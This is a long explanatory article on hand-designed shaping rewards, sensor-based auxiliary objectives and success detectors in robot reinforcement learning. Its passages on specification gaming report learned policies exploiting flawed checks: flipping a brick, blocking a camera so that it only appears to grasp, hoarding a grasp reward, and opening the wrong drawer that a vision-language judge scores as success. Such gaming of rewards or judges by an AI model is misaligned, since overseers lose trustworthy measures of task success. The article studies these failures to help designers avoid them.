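# Hand-designed shaping rewards and sensor-based auxiliary objectives in robot learning

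## How a robot learns from reward, and why extra signals are added

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use it for robots when they can recognise a good result but cannot easily write down the movements that produce one. However, a robot that starts from scratch almost never produces a good result by accident, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. Engineers therefore often add a second signal. A *shaping reward* is an extra reward for progress towards the goal, which the designer writes from knowledge of the task. An *auxiliary objective* is a further goal or training loss, separate from the task, that a computer can calculate from the robot's own data, such as camera images, touch readings and joint angles.

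### The arm and the block

The running example is a robot arm that has to grasp a block and lift it. *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, uses this task in simulation and on a real arm. The arm has a two-fingered gripper and faces a 20 cm square basket containing one coloured block. Twenty times a second, the controller receives an *observation*: images from cameras around the basket, the force and torque at the wrist, and the positions, velocities and torques of the joints. The joint readings are the arm's *proprioception*. The controller then outputs an *action* of five numbers, three for the gripper's velocity through space, one for the wrist's rotation and one for the fingers' speed.

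The *state* is the whole physical situation, including where the block lies. Many papers use "state" and "observation" interchangeably, and Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) do so explicitly in *Learning by Playing*. The difference matters here because the block's position is part of the state, but no sensor reports it directly. Computing such a quantity from sensor data is called *state estimation*.

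A *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that picks an action from what the robot observes. The *task reward* defines what the arm is meant to achieve: 1 at any step where the touch sensor is on and the gripper is at least 15 cm above the basket, and 0 at every other step. One attempt, from reset to time limit, is an *episode*. What the policy should maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later ones discounted:

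$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps (five seconds) adds 0.37 to the return, and one that arrives after 200 steps adds 0.13, so the arm gets a higher return by lifting early.

The *value function* V(s) is the return to expect from state s under a given policy. A close relative, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Many robot-learning algorithms train a network to estimate Q by pushing it towards agreement with its own estimate one step later:

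$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. This update, repeated often enough, carries a late reward back to the earlier actions that led to it.

The update needs only single steps of experience, so the algorithm can store them in a *replay buffer* and reuse them many times. The steps can come from any policy. Training one policy on data that another policy collected is called *off-policy learning*, and it saves a lot of robot time. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick. With one network update per step of experience, only a few of their controllers had learned to grasp after a million steps. With 40 updates per step, the first successful ones appeared after about 300,000 steps, or 2,000 episodes.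 Off-policy learning also lets the lifting policy learn from data that a second policy collects while training on a different reward. Riedmiller and colleagues call such a second policy an *intention*.

### Waiting for the first success

The lift reward is a *sparse reward*, meaning it is zero except in the few states that count as success. If random motion succeeds in one of every N episodes on average, the chance of seeing no success in n episodes is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−n/N). This chance is about 37% after N episodes and 5% after 3N.

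Until the first success, every step in the replay buffer has a reward of 0. The update becomes Q(s, a) ≈ 0 + γQ(s′, a′), which is satisfied by a Q of zero everywhere. Closing the fingers around the block then has the same value as moving them away from it. The algorithm improves the policy by shifting each action in the direction that increases Q, but here no direction does, apart from random variation due to the network's starting weights. The arm therefore keeps moving at random, and the next N episodes are no more likely to succeed than the last N. Even the first success provides little signal. With N = 1,600 and 150 steps per episode, the buffer then holds one rewarded step among 240,000.

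In *Quality Diversity under Sparse Interaction and Sparse Reward*, Huber, Helenon and colleagues (2023) ran 400,000 random arm trajectories in simulated scenes and measured how often they ended in a grasp. In the easiest scene, where a four-fingered hand started close to a crisps can, about one in 1,600 trajectories succeeded. In the hardest, where a two-fingered gripper started far from a cracker box, one in 100,000 did. The hand closed automatically as soon as it touched the object, which made grasping easier. At ten seconds per attempt, one grasp would take an average of about four and a half hours in the easiest scene and nearly twelve days in the hardest.

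The ten-second figure comes from a real robot arm used by Berscheid, Rühr and Kröger (2019). *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* shows how far a designer can reduce N without changing the reward. They scripted the motion (approach from above, close, lift) and left only the choice of grasp to the learner. Random choices then succeeded about 3% of the time, or once every five or six minutes. The reward was 1 for a successful grasp and 0 otherwise. After 23,000 attempts in 60 hours, the robot succeeded in 96.6% of its grasps when picking 10 objects out of a bin of 20. Whether a sparse reward stalls learning thus depends as much on what the robot does before it has learned anything as on the reward.

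In a DeepMind experiment by Hertweck and colleagues, a simulated arm learning from raw images never learned to lift a block from the task reward alone. In another, Popov and colleagues did train an arm to grasp a brick with a sparse reward, but they required a lift of only 3 cm and gave the controller the brick's position. The sparse reward also failed when the task was the full sequence of grasping one brick and stacking it on another.

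The rarity of a reward does not by itself determine how hard a task is. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines reward density as the share of all possible transitions between states that give more than the base reward, and calls a reward sparse when that share is positive but far below 1. Deleting transitions that gave no reward raised the density of a small test world, but random exploration then found the exit less often. In another test, simulated agents received an added reward for each laser beam they had to cross on the way to an exit. They learned best when the reward came at the moment of crossing, and worse with each step of delay, although the density stayed the same. An extra reward helps most when it coincides with a step that the task requires. Touching the block is such a step. Between 9% and 54% of the random trajectories of Huber and colleagues touched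 the object, so a reward for touch would usually arrive within the first dozen episodes.

In 2026, engineers often start with a vision-language-action model, a large network that has already learned from robot data to turn images and a written instruction into movements, and improve it by reinforcement learning. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) starts from models that succeed in 36%, 44% and 12% of attempts at three two-armed tasks, or about once every two to nine attempts. It raises these rates to 92%, 88% and 38% with one success-or-failure label per episode. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) lists many recent robot projects that use only sparse outcome rewards. Learning still stalls when the pretrained model almost never succeeds. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) keeps the 0-or-1 reward and rewords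 the instruction to produce different attempts. If the task is to open a drawer, any attempt that opens it earns the reward, whatever the wording.

### One formula of each kind

The plainest shaping reward for the block is the negative distance between gripper and block:

$$r_{\text{shape}} = -\lVert p_{\text{gripper}} - p_{\text{block}} \rVert$$

At 20 cm from its target the arm receives −0.20 per step, and at 5 cm it receives −0.05. Every movement changes the reward, so the arm has something to learn from in its first second. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) instead uses 1 − tanh(10d) as the reward for reaching a block, where d is the distance to the block. This reward stays between 0 and 1, and grasping and lifting earn higher fixed rewards.

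For the auxiliary objective, take all the pixels in a camera image that have the block's colour, and let z be their mean horizontal position. Hertweck and colleagues reward its change from one step to the next:

$$r_{\text{aux}} = \alpha\,\frac{z_t - z_{t-1}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}$$

With α = 1 the formula rewards moving the colour towards the right of the image, and with α = −1 it rewards moving it towards the left. If the image is 100 pixels wide and the patch shifts by five, the reward is 0.05 or −0.05. The formula does not directly reward grasping or lifting. The hope is that an arm that has learned to push the block on purpose will eventually pick it up.

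| | Distance to the block | Shift of the block's colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Joint angles; images or a tracking system | Images from one camera |
| Processing | Arm geometry, camera calibration, object detection, estimate of the block's position in space | Colour filter, average, memory of the previous value |
| Designer's knowledge | The gripper must reach the block, and which point on the block to aim for | The block's rough colour |

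In simulation, getting the distance takes no extra work because the program already stores every position. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses hand-written rewards of this kind as a comparison, and classes the positions behind them as privileged information that the learning agent does not get. On a real arm, somebody has to build and maintain everything in the processing row of the table. The colour formula needs far less, but it still uses task knowledge because a person picked the colour.

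### Fixed formulas and learned objectives

The term "auxiliary objective" is ambiguous about what is learned. Here, the robot learns policies that pursue the objective, but the colour formula that defines it is fixed, so the same two images give the same reward throughout training.

In other methods, a learned model produces the objective. Prediction-error curiosity, for example, trains a network to predict an encoding of what the robot will observe, and rewards the robot in proportion to the network's error. The first time the robot pushes the block, the error is large and so is the reward. After a few thousand pushes, the network predicts the result well, and the same push earns almost no reward. Because the objective changes during training, explaining why the arm did something at an earlier point requires the version of the network from that time.

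Rewards for novelty, surprise or control over the robot's own observations are also called *intrinsic rewards*, whether they are fixed or learned. An auxiliary objective can also be a training loss without a reward, such as a prediction task that helps the network form a better internal description of its images.

### Where the specification can go wrong

A *specification error* is a gap between what the designer wants and what the reward, as computed, encourages. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns high reward through such a gap without doing the task. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, stress that the learner in such cases often optimises the objective exactly as specified. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with the point that the two terms are not synonyms. For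 example, if the estimate of the block's position is 5 mm off, the distance reward contains an error, but the arm may still grasp the block, a little off centre. An error can also go unexploited for a time. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that a strong learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses.

The test for whether a robot has completed a task, or a stage of it, can be wrong. Popov and colleagues gave their robot arm a fixed reward for grasping a brick, and counted the brick as grasped once it was 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But they had measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues describe this as a reward that grew with the height of the brick's bottom face. A reply to a reader under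 the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* corrects this to a fixed shaping reward, given once the bottom face passed 3 cm.

An extra signal can change which behaviour is best, even when the test of success is sound. Suppose a designer gives the arm a reward of 0.1 for every step the gripper spends within 3 cm of the block, and ends the episode when the lift succeeds. Without discounting, an arm that lifts the block after 20 such steps collects 3, including 1 for the lift, while one that hovers for 150 steps collects 15. Popov and colleagues saw a similar problem in an arm that held on to its brick because stacking it would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking arrived. Some ways of adding an extra signal cannot change which behaviour is best.

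Even when both formulas are right, the measurement behind them can be wrong. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged from single-angle video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. Hertweck and colleagues found a similar problem without human judges. When too much of the background shared the block's colour, the arm stopped learning to handle the block and instead shifted the mean by covering coloured pixels with its gripper.

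## Defining success and measuring it

Shaping rewards and auxiliary objectives both rely on the task reward to define the goal, so an error in the task reward harms either approach. With shaping, the arm maximises the sum of the task and shaping rewards, so it learns whatever the task reward wrongly rewards. With auxiliary objectives, the engineer usually keeps a policy trained on the task reward alone. The error can also affect which data the arm collects. Riedmiller and colleagues built one version of their method with a learned scheduler, which favours the intentions that led to the most task reward over the last 50 episodes. If the success test rewards the wrong event, the arm spends more time near that event.

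Riedmiller and colleagues write a sparse task reward in this general form:

$$r(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s, s_g) \le \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here s_g is a goal state, d is a distance computed from some of the state variables, and ε is the tolerance. On a real robot, the engineer has to build d from measurable quantities. A state can count as a success regardless of the values of any variables that d leaves out.

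### Three tests, and what else would pass them

The lift test in the running example requires an active touch sensor and a gripper at least 15 cm up. The joint angles determine the gripper's height, so the test works on a real arm without a camera. However, neither reading shows that the gripper is holding the block. The test would also pass if the fingers set off the sensor by pressing on each other, if the sensor stuck in the "on" position, or if the gripper picked up some other object. These risks are minor with one block in an otherwise empty basket, but picking up the wrong object would be a serious risk in a cluttered bin.

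Other systems also check a grasp with the gripper's readings. In an example from *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the model controlling the robot treats a gap of zero between the closed fingers as a failed grasp and a gap of 4 cm as a successful one. The instructions in *CAPEX* (2026) are stricter. If no camera shows the object, the fingers must stay in contact with it through a deliberate 5 cm lift while the gap stays steady, which rules out an object that the fingers only brush. The check in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) combines the gripper's width with the wrist camera's view of the object, so it can also detect when the gripper has grasped the wrong object.

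A success check that uses only data from the robot's joints can pass many failed attempts. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot that passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. A script controlled the arms, and Bedi varied the objects' position, angle and friction so that some attempts failed. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that had passed a check based on joint data. The simulator's record of the objects showed that 47.6% of these cube transfers and 31.8% of these insertions had failed. These shares depend on how much Bedi disturbed the objects and how loose the check was. A detector that used the peg's position and size in the final camera image caught 94% of the failed insertions that had passed the check, while one that used joint velocities caught 65%. Bedi considers the 65% figure optimistic because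 the simulated sensors had no noise.

For stacking, Riedmiller and colleagues give a reward of 1 when the smaller block touches only other objects in the scene, not the robot or the ground. This excludes a block still in the gripper and one on the ground that leans against its neighbour. If the program only checks that the block is not touching the robot or the ground, a block that the arm has tossed counts as stacked until it lands. If the program also requires contact with another object, the tossed block counts when it bounces off the larger one. A stable stack earns far more because the reward arrives at every step, so this loophole matters mainly if the engineer ends the episode at the first reward. The test would also need to change for a scene with a box, because a block lying in the box might count as stacked.

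Hertweck and colleagues instead require that the first block sits properly on the second and that the gripper is open. An open gripper can still prop up a block, a case the contact test would reject. But the contact test is easy only in a simulator, where the program has a list of all contacts. Ordinary robot sensors do not detect whether two blocks touch.

The third test comes from Ball-in-a-Cup, a game in which the arm has to swing up a ball on a string and catch it in a cup. Hertweck and colleagues gave the policy only camera images and joint readings, and computed the auxiliary rewards from the images. They used a Vicon motion-capture system, which tracks positions with its own external cameras, only to decide whether the arm had caught the ball. A system that learns from raw sensors may therefore still need outside instrumentation to judge success. Here the lab needed it throughout the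 roughly three days of training, although the finished policy can play without it.

Motion capture gives positions, so the engineer has to define "caught" as the ball being inside some region around the cup. Depending on the region's boundaries, a ball that flies through it could count as caught for a step or two, and so could a ball that the string holds against the rim.

### People as judges

A person can judge outcomes that no simple rule captures, but only from what is visible. The robot hand that appeared to grasp an object by blocking the camera's view comes from a 2017 collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs without access to a written reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that a person watched two short clips and chose the one closer to the goal.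 The program fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the policy on it, and asked the person to compare more clips where it was most uncertain. About 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The same process produced the false grasp. Clips in which the hand covered the object looked like successes, so the fitted reward function assigned reward to that position.

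Automated judges make the same mistake. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes an attempt to pick up grapes in which the gripper never closed. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between the fingers, but two others showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and judged the attempt a success. A second viewpoint therefore helps only if the judge uses it properly. The instructions in *ARC* (2026) say to use the exterior view to judge how far the fingers are from the object and the wrist view to confirm a completed grasp. The wrist view cannot be used to judge distance because near and far objects look almost the same in it.

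Some recordings do not show whether the robot succeeded. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person labelled 200 videos from public robot datasets and marked 65 as unclear.

### Classifiers and the arithmetic of rare success

Training from scratch can take thousands of episodes, more than a person can comfortably judge, so many engineers first train a small image classifier to supply the reward. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites HIL-SERL, a system for reinforcement learning on real robots that uses a lightweight classifier of this kind. *AutoEval* (2025) also trains a classifier instead of writing a success rule for each task, but uses it to evaluate finished policies.

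*PAKT* (2026) describes how to collect training data for a success classifier. An operator steers the robot by remote control and holds down a button while the task counts as complete. Frames recorded with the button down become positive examples, about 1,500 per task, and all other frames become negative examples, about 3,000 per task. The operator deliberately includes near misses, such as a memory module that sits only partway in its slot or touches the wrong slot. The classifier then stays fixed while the policy trains.

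The near misses are there to reduce false positives, which matter far more when success is rare. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of failures that it accepts. Suppose that 0.1% of early episodes succeed, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 succeed and the detector accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 999 of the 99,900 failures. Only 95 of its 1,094 positive labels, or about 9%, are true. For a success rate p, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the true share is:

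$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

At p = 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to be just under 0.1% for half the positive labels to be true. At p = 30%, the original detector is good enough, since about 98% of its positive labels are true. Bedi's figures of 47.6% and 31.8% are the share of positive labels that are false, not false-positive rates.

A classifier that runs on every frame has many more chances to be wrong. If an episode has 150 frames and the errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 1% per frame produces at least one false reward in 78% of failed episodes. Real errors tend to cluster in similar frames, so the true figure would be lower.

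The harm from a success detector's errors depends on their pattern. If every failed episode has the same 1% chance of a reward, failing earns 0.01 on average and succeeding earns 0.95, so the best policy is still to succeed. The false rewards slow learning, and at a success rate of 0.1% there may be too many of them for the arm to learn from the true ones. A detector that consistently accepts one kind of failure is more dangerous, even if that failure is rare at first, because the arm can learn to produce it.

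### Vision-language models as success detectors

A vision-language model can answer questions about images, so an engineer can ask it whether an attempt succeeded without training a new classifier for each task. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. They report *balanced accuracy*, which averages the percentage of successes and the percentage of failures that a detector labels correctly. Random guessing would score 50%, and the best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. The models did well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks such as fitting parts into a board. All five models that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from, though two were only marginally worse.

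Balanced accuracy does not show the false-positive rate, but one of the 14 sources contains only failures, so the rate can be read directly from its results. GPT-4o accepted 47% of these failures as successes, and the open model Gemma 4 accepted 27%. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 60%, and 43% in a second run with different settings. These rates are rough because the source has only 30 episodes, all scripted. They are consistent with what Navasardyan and colleagues found in Gemma's written reasoning, which often mentioned the doubtful point but still concluded that the episode was a success. RoboFAC-7B, a specialised detector, accepted none of the 30 failures, but on another source it also rejected 28 of 30 successes, which would make it almost useless as a reward.

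Chen tested newer models and RoboJev-27B, a detector he trained on about 52,600 robot episodes. One test set came from the SO-101, a type of arm also in RoboJev's training data. The other came from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera set-up that were not in its robot training data.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 arm (268 episodes) | Balanced accuracy, other labs and robots (459 episodes) |
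|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| Robometer-4B | 67.7% | 59.8% |

The comparison is uneven because the GPT and Claude models received four frames per attempt, while RoboJev received ten or more. Still, every detector did worse on the second set. If the false-positive and false-negative rates were equal, a balanced accuracy of 78% would mean a false-positive rate of 22%. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about one in 280 positive labels would be correct. Chen did not measure how well a policy learns from RoboJev's labels.

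Engineers can reduce false positives by requiring the detector to be more confident before it reports a success. *VLAW* (2026) found that its model labeled too many failures as successes when asked for a plain yes or no, so it counts an attempt as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. A higher threshold also makes the detector miss more real successes. Navasardyan and colleagues instead cropped the video to the region where the outcome is decided, which raised Gemini's balanced accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7%.

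Liu and colleagues choose which episodes and images the vision-language model judges. A video generator takes the first image of an episode and produces a clip of the task being completed. If no camera frame from the real episode resembles the end of this clip, the episode gets a success reward of 0 without querying the model. Otherwise, the model judges the most similar frame, with the starting image and the generated ending for comparison. In a small test on closing a tap, reference images raised the model's accuracy from 42% to 100%. The choice of frame affected accuracy just as much. The model made no errors when the arm was close to an expert's final pose, but when the arm was far from it, the model accepted 20% of both successes and failures, so its answers did not distinguish between them. Skipping episodes with no matching frame should also raise p in the formula above, since a larger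 share of the judged episodes are real successes.

### When a policy trains on the detector's errors

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that training a policy with a success detector that scores a particular failure too highly can make that failure more common. Their simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained the policy on the success probability from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. The share of attempts that opened the correct drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, while the share that failed by opening the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When they used the simulator's measure of completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a real arm, the policies trained on Robometer opened the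 wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's measure and 8.3% for the policy before either kind of training.

An engineer could easily miss this, because the success rate went up and Robometer seemed accurate. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts in which little happened. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. It scored opening the wrong drawer much higher than doing almost nothing, so training turned idle attempts into both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

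Robometer's published training method also ends an episode once the success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with only 73% of successes.

To fix this, they re-rendered each attempt with every object that the instruction does not mention back in its starting position, then scored the new images. An attempt that only opened the upper drawer then looks like one in which nothing happened. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points. The method requires a simulator or some other way to redraw the scene, which a real camera does not provide.

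### Where current systems get their labels

Recent projects that fine-tune vision-language-action models on real robots still often use rules or people to judge success. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses a hand-written success rule for each task, but allows a trained classifier instead. Before reinforcement learning starts, the model trains on demonstrations until it succeeds in at least about 30% of attempts. Starting at that level gives the model rewards to learn from and makes an imperfect success detector much less harmful than it would be for a robot learning from scratch.

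In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a human operator labeled each attempt to put a green container in a bowl, a task the starting policy never completed. Each training run used 160 attempts of at most 30 seconds, so an operator could watch them all in 80 minutes. Labeling by hand would not work for the real arm of Hertweck and colleagues, which needed about 9,000 episodes over six days to learn to lift a block from scratch. Its labels all came automatically from the touch sensor and the gripper's height.

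## Writing a shaping reward by hand

To add a shaping reward once the success test is in place, a designer splits the task into stages, chooses a measurement of progress for each, turns each measurement into a bounded number, and sets the weights. Popov and colleagues did this for a task that random motion almost never completes, and they reported both the versions that failed and the one that worked. Their simulated arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The controller received the joint angles and speeds, the position and orientation of both bricks, and each brick's position relative to the *pinch point*, where the fingertips would meet if the gripper closed. The controller could in principle compute the relative positions from the other inputs, but without them the arm needed two to three times as much experience.

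### Stages, measurements and bounded terms

A stage is most useful if every successful attempt has to pass through it. To stack one brick on another, for example, the arm has to reach the first brick, grasp it and place it on the second. *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025) also treats the possible endings of an attempt as stages with their own rewards. The arm receives a bonus for moving on from approaching to grasping, and a failed grasp receives a smaller penalty than losing the object out of reach, because the arm has completed part of the task.

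Each stage then needs a measurement. Popov and colleagues measured reaching by the distance from the pinch point to the brick, and grasping by the brick's height, which is only indirect evidence of a grasp. *CoorDex* (2026), in which a humanoid robot grabs a bottle as it walks, counts a grasp when the fingertips are on average within 10 cm of the bottle and at least two of them, including the thumb, press with more than 1 newton. A real arm without touch sensors can use its gripper motor to detect a grasp. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), the program registers a grasp when the gripper is commanded to close but cannot reach the commanded position, since something must be between the fingers.

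A raw distance is awkward as a reward term because it is unbounded. When the arm is a metre from the block, the distance term gives −1 per step, which outweighs a bonus of 0.25 for grasping. Designers therefore usually pass the distance d, in metres, through a bounded function, such as the 1 − tanh(10d) in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) and *HANDFUL* (2026) use 1 − tanh(5d), which decays more slowly, and *COWBOY* (2026) uses exp(−5d).

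| Distance | 1 − tanh(10d) | 1 − tanh(5d) | exp(−5d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.0001 | 0.013 | 0.082 |
| 20 cm | 0.036 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 5 cm | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 1 cm | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The choice of function determines where the arm gets useful feedback. At 50 cm from the block, moving one centimetre closer raises the reward by about 0.00002 with the steepest function and 0.004 with the exponential. An arm that starts at that distance would learn almost nothing from the steepest function until it moved closer by chance.

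The designer also has to choose which two points to measure the distance between. *HANDFUL* measures from the palm. *COWBOY* measures from the point on the hand furthest from the object, so the reward is high only when the whole hand is close.

### Weights and gates

Popov and colleagues set the values so that the arm earns more per step the further it gets:

| Stage | Condition or measurement | Reward per step |
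|---|---|---|
| Reach | Pinch point inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | First brick sits on the second | 1.00 |
| Approach (smooth) | Distance from the pinch point to the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Carry (smooth) | During a grasp, distance from the first brick to its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The two smooth terms reward progress between the stages that earn fixed rewards. Without the carrying term, the arm earns 0.25 wherever it takes the brick, so moving it closer to the second brick earns nothing more.

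Simulator benchmarks also give smaller rewards for early steps than for later ones. According to its documentation, robosuite, a simulator for robot manipulation, caps the reward for reaching a door handle at 0.25, compared with 1 for opening the door. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, which defines a block-stacking task, gives up to 2 for reaching the first cube and between 4 and 5 for holding it, depending on how close the held cube is to its target position on the second cube.

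Another common method is to add up weighted terms and *gate* some of them, so that they count only when a condition holds. One of the grasping policies in *COWBOY* can earn up to 1 for bringing the hand close, 0.5 for curling the fingers, 2 for lifting and 4 for bringing the object to its goal, minus a small penalty on its actions. The lifting and goal terms count only when the object has left the table and the hand is within 15 cm of it. A hand that hovers beside the object can therefore earn at most 1.5 per step, while one that has lifted it earns about 2.5 or more. *CoorDex* gates its lifting and door-opening terms on contact, because the robot might otherwise collect them without touching the object.

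The weights in a shaping reward mean little without the units of the terms they multiply. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) gives the object's height a weight of 100 and grasping its handle a weight of 10. If the height is in metres, lifting the object by 10 cm earns 10 per step, the same as grasping it.

### Four versions of the stacking reward

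Popov and colleagues trained the arm on four combinations of the terms in their table. They also repeated the experiment, starting some episodes with the first brick already in the gripper.

| Reward | All episodes start with both bricks on the table | Some episodes start with a brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stack only | No progress | No progress |
| Grasp and stack | Learns to grasp, very slowly | Some controllers learn to stack |
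| Reach, grasp and stack | Learns to grasp much sooner, but gets no further | Better than from the table alone |
| Full composite, with the smooth terms | Learns to stack | Learns to stack faster and more reliably |

The arm learned the task from ordinary starting positions only with the full composite reward. Training took just under 10 million steps, which Popov and colleagues estimated at less than 10 hours on 16 robots. Their trained stacking policy succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions. With each partial reward, the arm learned the rewarded stages but failed at the first stage where it again had to find the next reward by chance.

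Changing where the episodes start was even more effective. Popov and colleagues took a controller that could already stack, let it run for a random number of steps, and then handed the arm over to the learner, so that episodes began at every point along a successful attempt. The stack reward alone was then enough, and every training run produced a reliable policy within 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 robots. An episode that starts just before the bricks meet often ends in success, and the Q update then carries the value of that success back to slightly earlier starting points. This method requires successful attempts, which can come from a human demonstrator or a policy that already solves part of the task. A designer who has neither still needs a shaping reward.

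A few well-chosen starting points may not be enough for a robot to learn from a sparse reward. *Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm on four tasks, including placing a banana on a cracker box. In 15% of training episodes the hand started above the grasp point, in another 15% it already held the object, and in 10% it held the object above the goal. With a reward of 1 for success at the last step and 0 otherwise, the arm did not even learn to reach the objects from ordinary starts. The sparse stacking reward of Popov and colleagues also failed with only two kinds of starting state. But the two studies also differ in other ways. *Support2Sim* used PPO, an algorithm that discards each batch of experience after learning from it, so a rare success had little time to influence the policy.

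Chopra and colleagues also wrote a dense reward, which gives feedback at nearly every step. Before penalties, each stage has its own range of scores: up to 1.2 for approach, about 1.8 to 3.85 for alignment, 4 to 5 for grasping, 5 to 5.9 for lifting, 6 to 7 for carrying, 7 to 8 for release and 10 for success. After 3 million steps, the arm lifted the banana in 119 of 128 trials but never placed it. In the other three tasks, it reached the object and stopped before grasping.

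One possible reason is that an arm hovering in perfect alignment already earns 3.85, so closing the fingers adds as little as 0.15 at first, and a clumsy attempt may incur the penalty for disturbing other objects. Chopra and colleagues did not test other weights, so the short training budget may equally be the cause. PPO had a budget of 20 million steps per task on the Meta-World benchmark, which also uses hand-written rewards.

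Policies that imitated a scripted expert did far better, succeeding in 91% of trials on average. They were trained on 3,000 demonstrations per task, half of which included deliberate noise. The script and the dense reward draw on much the same knowledge of the task. If a designer can already write a program that does the task in simulation, it may be harder to pass that knowledge to a policy through a reward than through demonstrations.

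### Three failures

Popov and colleagues saw three unexpected behaviours while designing their reward. In the first, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The reach and grasp terms give the same reward for every grip that gets the brick off the table. A bad grip therefore brings no less reward than a good one until the arm has stacked the brick at least once using a good grip, and by then it may have settled into the bad grip.

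*Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) addresses the same problem in a robot hand that moves an object to a target position and angle. The hand can reach the target while holding the object too loosely to do anything further with it. The reward therefore includes a term that compares how secure the grip is with how secure it was at the start of the episode, and a large penalty for dropping the object. *HANDFUL* has a hand grasp one block and then push another, and rewards it for bringing a chosen set of fingers close to the first block.

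In the second failure, the arm held on to its brick to keep earning the grasping reward. Suppose 20 steps remain and holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, for a total of 5. If the arm lets go, it earns nothing for 5 steps while its fingers open and the brick settles. It then earns 1 per step for the remaining 15 steps if the stack succeeds, and nothing if it fails. If the probability of success is p, letting go earns 15p on average, which is more than 5 only if p is greater than 1/3.

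The smooth carrying term makes this worse. It raises the reward for holding the brick to as much as 0.5 per step when the brick is right above its target. Holding then earns 10, and p must exceed 2/3. In general, with T steps left, a gap of k steps and a holding reward of h per step, releasing is better if

$$p > \frac{hT}{T-k}$$

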